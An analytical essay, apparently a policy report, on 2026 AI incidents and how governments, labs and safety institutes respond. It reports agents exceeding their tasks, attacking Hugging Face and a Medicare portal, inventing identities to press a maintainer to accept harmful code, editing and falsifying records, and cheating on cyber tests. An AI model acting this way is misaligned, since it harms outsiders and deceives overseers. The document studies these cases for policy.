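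Such deadlines also start when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done, and a rule requiring it to report within 72 hours of finding out would not have made it find out sooner.

The EU has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk, and to fine developers that refuse. Governments had therefore prepared at least one way to stop a dangerous model. But the power applies to models on the European market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

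The American federal government has acted through announcements. On 9 October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement named no penalties. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, none of which officials had processed. A week after the announcement, the task force was working to a 120-day deadline, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

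### The British institute's own incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving one of its testing systems. The institute had been comparing an old cyber range with a new one, running seven models on them 122 times in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an AI agent went beyond its task in 10 of those runs and acted on the open internet against real people and organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

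Agents went out of bounds in ten of 122 runs (8%), but the rate differed widely between models. Mythos 5 did so in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so the nine runs are not separate pieces of evidence. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same problem, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

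In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody objected publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The objector was a student in Texas, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, though some of the actions had limited effects.

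The agents began acting out of bounds on 25 July, and this went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, so the behaviour was only caught by general security monitoring. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to imitate what a capable human attacker would have, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the problem without exceeding its task. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also exceeded their task in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because the institute had not thought models trained to behave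 well would need that instruction. AISI can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its evidence on this is mixed.

It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier, weaker models. According to the report, "We did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced."

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reviewed how it designs them. By then it could resume most of its testing. The pause had a drawback, because OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models on 22 September, while it was still in force.

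### Controlled exposure or surprise

AISI defends what happened as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". This defence has considerable merit. A dangerous tendency appeared in a small number of runs, in front of people who could recognise it and shut it down, and other testers could read about it a week after the alert. Conservationists arranged a similarly limited encounter when they had bettongs live with a few cats.

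The conservationists, however, kept their cats inside a fence. AISI's agents deceived people who did not know about the test and had not agreed to take part. The institute admits that in several cases there was no technical barrier and human vigilance was the only safeguard. It found the behaviour by accident while comparing two cyber ranges.

AISI concedes in the same report that the agents went to "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It was founded to prevent such surprises, and it had some clues. In April 2026 it had described an agent that worked out the name of the organisation testing it, despite precautions against this. On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests.

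As with the attack on Hugging Face, nobody had to predict exactly what agents would do in order to limit what they could reach. A finding about cheating is not enough to predict that an agent will invent people to lobby a stranger, but AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It lacked them only in a test of hacking ability with the safety filters off, where they would seem to matter most.

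Surprise describes the events of 25 July better than controlled exposure does, but controlled exposure fits the week after the alert fairly well. The institute had prepared for a criminal who uses a model as a weapon, and it copied the criminal's working conditions so closely that it gave the model an opportunity of its own. In the ecologists' terms, this looks like level 2, a practised response to a somewhat different threat. AISI then learned quickly by trial and error, like Dennett's Skinnerian creatures. Foresight still deserves some of the credit, because in 2023 somebody had paid for a team that could read the transcripts and had a reason to publish them.

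### The coordination gap

A more general complaint about these bodies is that they can recognise a threat but cannot stop it. Isaak Mengesha, who later led the study of capabilities for an AI crisis, made a version of this argument in March 2026. He accepts that prevention should come first, but argues that developers' frameworks consist almost entirely of preventive measures, such as tests and conditions for release, with little on what companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would do together if prevention failed. He calls this the coordination gap.

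One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. No single company's framework covers that situation. The developer, the firms whose computers hold the copies and the government would each have to guess what the others would do, and some of them would be talking to each other for the first time.

Mengesha thinks the gap will not close by itself, because a company that slows down or keeps an emergency team on standby bears the whole cost, while everybody shares the benefit. A company may also prefer to stay vague, since a published promise to act at a certain point limits what it can do later. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a shared catastrophe. When nobody knew exactly how much would be enough, contributions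 collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position, because nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people can permanently lose control of it.

Other fields have partly solved this problem by agreeing on procedures beforehand. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators share a standard scale for classifying accidents, so they needn't argue about terms during one. Mengesha proposes a similar system for AI, called a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a library of possible crises. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to these crises, stating what would cause them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.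 The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps. A company might also post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

The bond is the strongest part of the proposal because it would make it costly to break a promise like the one Anthropic dropped in February. Companies would also resist it most, and it needs an authority with real powers, which most countries lack. Without such an authority, developers could file plans too vague to be wrong. Mengesha responds that a registry is worth having if it leaves people better coordinated than they are now, even if it guarantees nothing. The registry would probably meet that low standard.

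In July 2025, a year before the July incidents, RAND gave governments more specific advice in a report on emergency responses to loss of control, which the British government had commissioned. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND advised governments and developers to first agree on what loss of control is and how to detect it. It also advised developers to decide in advance how to raise an alarm and contain a system quickly, and governments to consider making reports compulsory and to protect whistleblowers.

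Reporting has advanced furthest, with three laws and the American announcement, but there is no agreed definition of an incident. California requires a death or an injury, while AISI declared an incident when nobody had been hurt. Containment is still mostly left to whoever is running the model. In July 2026 one operator took an hour after the alert to contain the problem, and another did not know for a week that it had anything to contain. Stronger measures are so far only proposals. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has suggested an off switch that several countries would hold jointly, and wants cloud companies to be liable for AI systems that escape human control and run on their machines. Britain's national risk register still lists AI as a chronic risk, not an emergency.

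AISI describes its role as finding problems, understanding them and sharing what it learns before more capable systems come into use, so the institutes can reply that stopping models was never their job. A practical argument for keeping this work separate from enforcement is that developers let AISI switch off their filters because they regard it as a trusted partner, and they might be less willing to do so for a regulator that could use the results to block a product. AISI also works on responding to problems, not just recognising them. In July 2026 it described attacking AI companies' internal monitors to see whether the monitors would catch a misbehaving system, and in October it set out the technical practices it thought developers most urgently needed.

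The ministers' reply is weaker. They want existing regulators to deal with AI at the point of use, which works for a medical chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. But the agents in both July incidents were running inside organisations that were testing them, not at any point of use. AISI, the government's own institute, has identified this gap and now warns that harm can come from capable agents in internal research.

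Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has at least recognised the growing risks of AI. At his request, AISI published a letter about them on 30 November 2026. It wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). The same day, Burnham told MPs that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In September, however, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months.

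Burnham has asked the companies to be open about what they know and offered them AISI's help with testing, but he has not yet required either. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the task force and company leaders met in Washington on 3 December and set deadlines for four goals of an existing accord. One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is not binding, so a company whose auditor found something alarming would still decide for itself what to do.

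## What near misses and small disasters teach

People who doubt that governments will act on a description of an AI disaster often expect them to act after a small one. Prey can learn this way too, as the bettongs did during 18 months among a few cats, so learning from small disasters would not set human societies apart. It could still save them if institutions learned from harm they survived and AI caused harm on that scale before it caused anything worse.

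### Focusing events

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, tried to explain in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments take up some problems and ignore others for years. He thought that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately, and that policy changes when somebody brings them together. A focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that moves a neglected problem onto the political agenda, can create an opportunity to do this, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window closes once attention moves on, so it mostly helps people who already have a proposal written.

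Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997). By the time the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Hurricanes caused far more damage but had less effect on policy. Birkland thought this was partly because no organised group was pressing for better hurricane policy, whereas seismologists and engineers had proposals ready after every earthquake. In this respect AI is more like earthquakes than hurricanes, since researchers have been writing proposals for years.

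Birkland warned in a later article that many "lessons learned" reports exist mainly to show that the authorities have done something. He wanted evidence that a policy had changed because of what the event revealed, since a law passed after a disaster may have been in preparation before it.

### Floods and forgetting

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher compared flood insurance in American communities from 1990 to 2007 to measure what householders learn from floods. In the year after a flood, the number of policies in a flooded community rose by about 9%. It then fell steadily and was back to normal after about nine years. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with the flooded ones, the increase was about a third as large.

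A flood should change a well-informed person's estimate of the risk by less than this. Suppose a resident knows that a river has flooded in five of the last fifty years and puts the yearly chance at 10%. A flood the next year would raise the estimate to six in 51, or about 12%. If another resident remembered only the last five years, all dry before the flood, that person's estimate would rise from zero to 20%, then return to zero after five more dry years. Gallagher's figures are closer to the second resident's pattern. Some people forget the flood, and others move in afterward and never knew about it. Staff in ministries and AI companies also change jobs, so an institution that relies on their memories of an incident will probably lose the lesson too.

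People in the dry communities learned something from news coverage, but much less than people learned from flooding in their own streets. This counts against the hope that countries will learn from one another's AI incidents.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, studied support for public spending rather than private insurance by asking 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparation. People whom disasters had affected badly in the past ten years gave it less than $1 million more than those who had hardly been affected, a difference well within the margin of error. Official records of damage and injuries in each person's county did not predict the answers, and neither did people's own estimates of how likely a disaster was. The most patient respondents, however, gave preparation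 about $2 million more than the least patient.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement with Gallagher. The survey counted people as affected even if the flood had hit them nine years earlier, and on Gallagher's figures its effect would have worn off by then. The two studies also measured different things. Gallagher's householders bought insurance, which pays for flood damage but doesn't prevent it, so even they had learned to expect a flood without necessarily learning to prevent the damage.

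Bechtel and Mannino then ran an experiment in which they told randomly chosen respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the amount those respondents allocated to preparation by about $5 million, much more than living through a disaster seemed to. People apparently needed to hear that preparation works, which they don't learn from experiencing a disaster.

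### When a near miss reassures

Most dangerous situations end without harm, and people can interpret such an escape in opposite ways. For a paper in *Management Science* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley gave students and NASA staff an account of a spacecraft project whose manager had made some doubtful decisions. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck kept a fault from ruining it. People judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

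Dillon and Tinsley also asked people to decide whether to drive a rover across Mars when a storm might damage it. Those who had heard about earlier storms that did no harm were more willing to drive on. They worried less about a storm, though they did not think one had become less likely.

NASA had made this mistake itself. Insulating foam had broken off and struck space shuttles on several flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its seven astronauts.

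In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that the effect depends on how people think of the event. People tend to take fewer precautions if they see a hurricane that missed them as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Somebody therefore has to explain what nearly went wrong, but the people who know most about it may find it embarrassing.

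Aviation has found a way to get pilots to report near misses despite the embarrassment. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the American authorities set up a confidential system, run by NASA, for reporting such incidents. Regulators generally waive the penalty for an unintentional mistake if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system works because the waiver gives pilots a reason to report, and because other pilots fly the same routes in similar aircraft and can use the warnings.

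### Texas freezes twice

In February 2011 a cold spell froze equipment at power stations across Texas, and the grid operator had to cut power to about 3.2 million customers in rolling blackouts. Federal investigators recommended that power companies protect their plants against the cold, and noted that many companies had not followed similar advice after a freeze in 1989. The 2011 recommendations were not binding, and a company that didn't pay to insulate its pipes would lose money only if another severe freeze came.

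In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power, many of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. The grid came within about five minutes of a collapse that could have taken weeks or months to repair.

Four months later Texas required power companies to prepare for winter, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The grid got through cold spells in December 2022 and January 2024 without rolling blackouts. The lesson of 2011 was therefore correct, specific and affordable, but Texas adopted it only after the larger disaster, which earlier action could have prevented or at least reduced. A state can survive repeated grid failures, so it can still learn from the second or third.

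### The dispute over AI warning shots

A warning shot is a limited, survivable incident that shows what a larger disaster of the same kind would be like. How fast AI spreads will partly determine whether there are any AI warning shots and whether they would help.

In an optimistic essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, and will take decades to transform the economy. New methods can appear suddenly, but firms have to turn them into products, and people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their factories around the motors. Where mistakes can do serious harm, the need for safety slows progress further. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop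 because developers had to show that each improvement worked on real roads before they could attempt the next.

On this view, small failures come early and people have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital program meant to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because it had learned to look for antibiotics that doctors had already prescribed for the sepsis. Their best example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and largely recovered the same afternoon. Automated trading probably played a part. Within five weeks regulators had approved new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share whose price moves too far. They could act quickly because they had legal authority over the exchanges and had used a broader version of the same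 remedy since the crash of 1987.

Narayanan and Kapoor assume, however, that the risks of AI come mainly from using it rather than developing it. The worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, where none of the obstacles they expect to slow AI down applied. OpenAI did not have to persuade customers or redesign factories before it launched its agents.

Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, expected little from warning shots. In an October 2022 essay, he treated COVID-19 as a practice run. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly. Few people had a stake in continuing that research, and public money paid for much of it. Soares argued that if governments could not stop it even after the pandemic, they were unlikely to stop AI, which some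 of the world's richest companies back.

His comparison is good, although the pandemic was an unclear warning about laboratories because scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from one. Governments may also respond later than an observer expects. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, the American president ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous of these experiments. An order in one country is still far from the agreement Soares had in mind.

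### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a more general reason for pessimism. His model has two rivals who are each close to deploying an AI system more capable than people at nearly everything. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *π* the chance that the system is safe, and *D* the loss that each rival suffers if it is not. In the simplest version the winner takes the whole prize. The rival who deploys first can expect

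*L* = *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the one who holds back can expect

*F* = −(1 − *π*)*D*

The second rival gets no prize but suffers the same disaster, because a catastrophe would not spare the country or company that had been careful. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

*L* − *F* = *πV* − *I*

The size of the disaster doesn't affect which choice is better, because each side faces the same risk of it either way. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 for each side, and the system has an even chance of being safe. Going first is worth −460 and holding back is worth −500, so going first is better by 40. If a warning shot then convinces everyone that the disaster would be twice as bad, the figures become −960 and −1,000, and going first is still better by 40.

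In this example, a developer with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 1,020, because only then would the expected gain exceed the expected loss. A developer with a rival would deploy for a prize of 20. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets larger.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one side holds back, the other deploys the same risky system at once. If holding back gave some chance that nobody would deploy until the system was safer, the cautious side would face a smaller risk of disaster, and *D* would no longer cancel. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reached a different conclusion because its players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that study, if the disaster is bad enough compared with the advantage of being first, both players can safely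 choose restraint. The disagreement is about whether one side's caution can still affect the other's.

Tan also treats a warning shot as news about *D*, but people learn more about *π* from most real incidents. The attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had less control over its agents than it had believed, not that human extinction would be worse than anyone had thought. In the example above, if the news lowers the chance of safety from a half to a tenth, going first and holding back are both worth −900, so going first no longer has an advantage. This is some comfort, but only while the prize is modest. With a prize of 10,000, going first would still be better by 990.

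A warning shot can also make a developer hurry. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. It then has an extra reason to go first, worth a tenth of *D*, or 100 in the example, and this grows with the size of the disaster. Such a developer would speed up after an incident that it blamed on its rival's carelessness. A developer whose own models had misbehaved might instead see less reason to hurry. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all misbehaved in 2026.

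According to Tan, a warning shot helps only if it leads people to change the payoffs. Governments could make a developer deposit a large sum, and keep it if the developer deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. Alternatively, the rivals could agree to share the prize, and if they shared it equally, neither would gain by going first. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice *D* to remove the problem completely, which nobody could pay if *D* were the end of civilisation. A smaller deposit would still help, and he thinks deposits are best suited to survivable disasters.

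### After the incidents of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, enough incidents had occurred to test these views. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and other models had misbehaved during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute. A faulty set-up in another test had let a Meta model reach the internet and break into an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent had also got into a public data portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme.

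California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, which in law means something that interferes with rights the whole community shares. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

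California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If that is right, outsiders had been learning from about a third of the cases. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each entity, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count violations in a way that produced a far larger one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and a judge to order the company to change them. These measures would do more to change its incentives.

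Other attorneys general have asked OpenAI for information. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model behind the attack as one the company "released". The model was an internal prototype, so officials who remember it as released could easily write a rule about releases that would not have covered it.

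Australia's reaction went further. The agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI has said it found out in August, and it told the government in September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator that would enforce safety standards on every company offering the most advanced models in Australia. The requirements at least fit what went wrong, since companies would have to control security throughout development, not just after release, and notify the government quickly when a model acted against its developer's intentions.

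Albanese also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. One proposes a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the recommendations on compulsory reporting and criminal law only ask the government to "consider" such measures or explore options. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

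Much of this was already under way. In mid-July, two months before Australia learned of the breach, Albanese had set up an Office of AI and promised national standards. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) lists energy, copyright, productivity, education and labour rights among the subjects of those standards. Gupta's *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (2026) reports that the government expected to legislate early in 2027 and had recently established an AI safety institute. So before the breach became public, Australia was already preparing a bill, mostly about data centres and artists' rights. The breach gave people who wanted safety rules a chance to add them. This is close to what Kingdon described, and it suggests that a country with no bill in preparation would have moved more slowly.

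Australian ministers also interpreted the near miss in both ways Dillon and Tinsley describe. Albanese called the direct effects minor but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the review showed that the country's cyber security agencies were among the best in the world, and that Australians should feel "an enormous sense of confidence". The review itself, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* from the prime minister's department, more usefully assessed whether the government was ready for dangers from AI in general, including how its arrangements for other crises would cope.

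It also recommended finding ways to encourage reports of near misses, for example by protecting developers that come forward. This resembles the system for pilots but conflicts with the approach in California, where OpenAI's admissions to investigators have become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that expects to be sued over whatever it reports will report less. But OpenAI had been free to publish all its incidents and, by the state's count, had left out most of them. Aviation regulators are lenient with pilots who report promptly and penalize those who stay silent, and an AI regulator could do the same.

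OpenAI reacted too. Reuters reported on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers intend. A company in a race had held back a product, but this seems only weak evidence against Tan because OpenAI gave up little. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and nobody expected either model to win the whole prize. OpenAI had also tested models against its own standards before July, so the incidents may have made it stricter without being the only reason for the decision.

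Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that the government might eventually legislate on testing before release. The incidents cannot have prompted him, because OpenAI's agents set up their message board that same day. A month later, eWeek reported, the testing system was still voluntary and the government had not committed to changing it. By then the AI Security Institute had changed its own testing rules, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

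In October, Politico published a confidential draft proposal that Anthropic had been circulating. It would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety campaigners thought it weaker than the main bill already before the United States Congress.

| Response | Position in early December 2026 | What existed before the incidents became public |
|---|---|---|
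| California's lawsuit | Filed, with no judgment yet | General laws on unfair business and public nuisance |
| Australian regulator and compulsory reporting | Announced, with a bill due in 2027 | A plan for AI standards, mainly on other subjects |
| Australian crime of failing to prevent harm by AI | Under consideration | Not part of the announced plan |
| Compulsory testing in Britain | No commitment | A minister had said that legislation was possible |
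| Federal law in the United States | Proposals only | Voluntary review before release |
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | Carried out, and a successor released | The company's own safety standards |
| New testing rules at Britain's AI Security Institute | In force | Stricter network controls in its other tests |

The organisations that ran the tests changed their behaviour within weeks or months, but none of these legislatures had yet passed a law in response. That is not unusually slow, since the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months and Texas acted only after a second disaster. Soares underestimated how much governments would react, but he may still be right that their reactions won't change much.

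If the Australian bill passes in its stronger form, it will come closest to what Tan recommends, because every advanced developer that wants to operate there would face the same penalties, and no company would fall behind a rival by obeying. But Australia is a small market, and a developer could leave it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts that any fine could be large enough and wants the heads of AI companies to be criminally liable. He takes this position even though his university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

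### What the small incidents may leave out

People have been able to learn from survivable AI incidents sooner than many feared. But these incidents help people prepare for a larger disaster only if it resembles them. Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents wrote down their reasoning and falsified their records clumsily. A more capable system might leave less evidence, and people can't learn from incidents they don't notice. If developers train away each failure they notice, the remaining failures may be ones they can't detect.

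Governments can at least decide beforehand what a small incident should change. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments review their plans whenever events reach signposts agreed in advance, because otherwise they tend to react to whichever risk has most of their attention. A signpost might be the first time an AI agent enters a government system. Ministers would then have to reconsider their plans even if the effects were minor and the newspapers had lost interest.

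They also need to know whom to call. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI told Australia about the breach in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. In March 2026 Chatham House, a foreign affairs institute in London, had pointed out that governments tend to build their crisis networks during crises. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when urgent messages had taken hours to get through. The leaders of the G20 countries first met in November 2008, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Both crises lasted long enough for people to improvise, but the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew it had begun.
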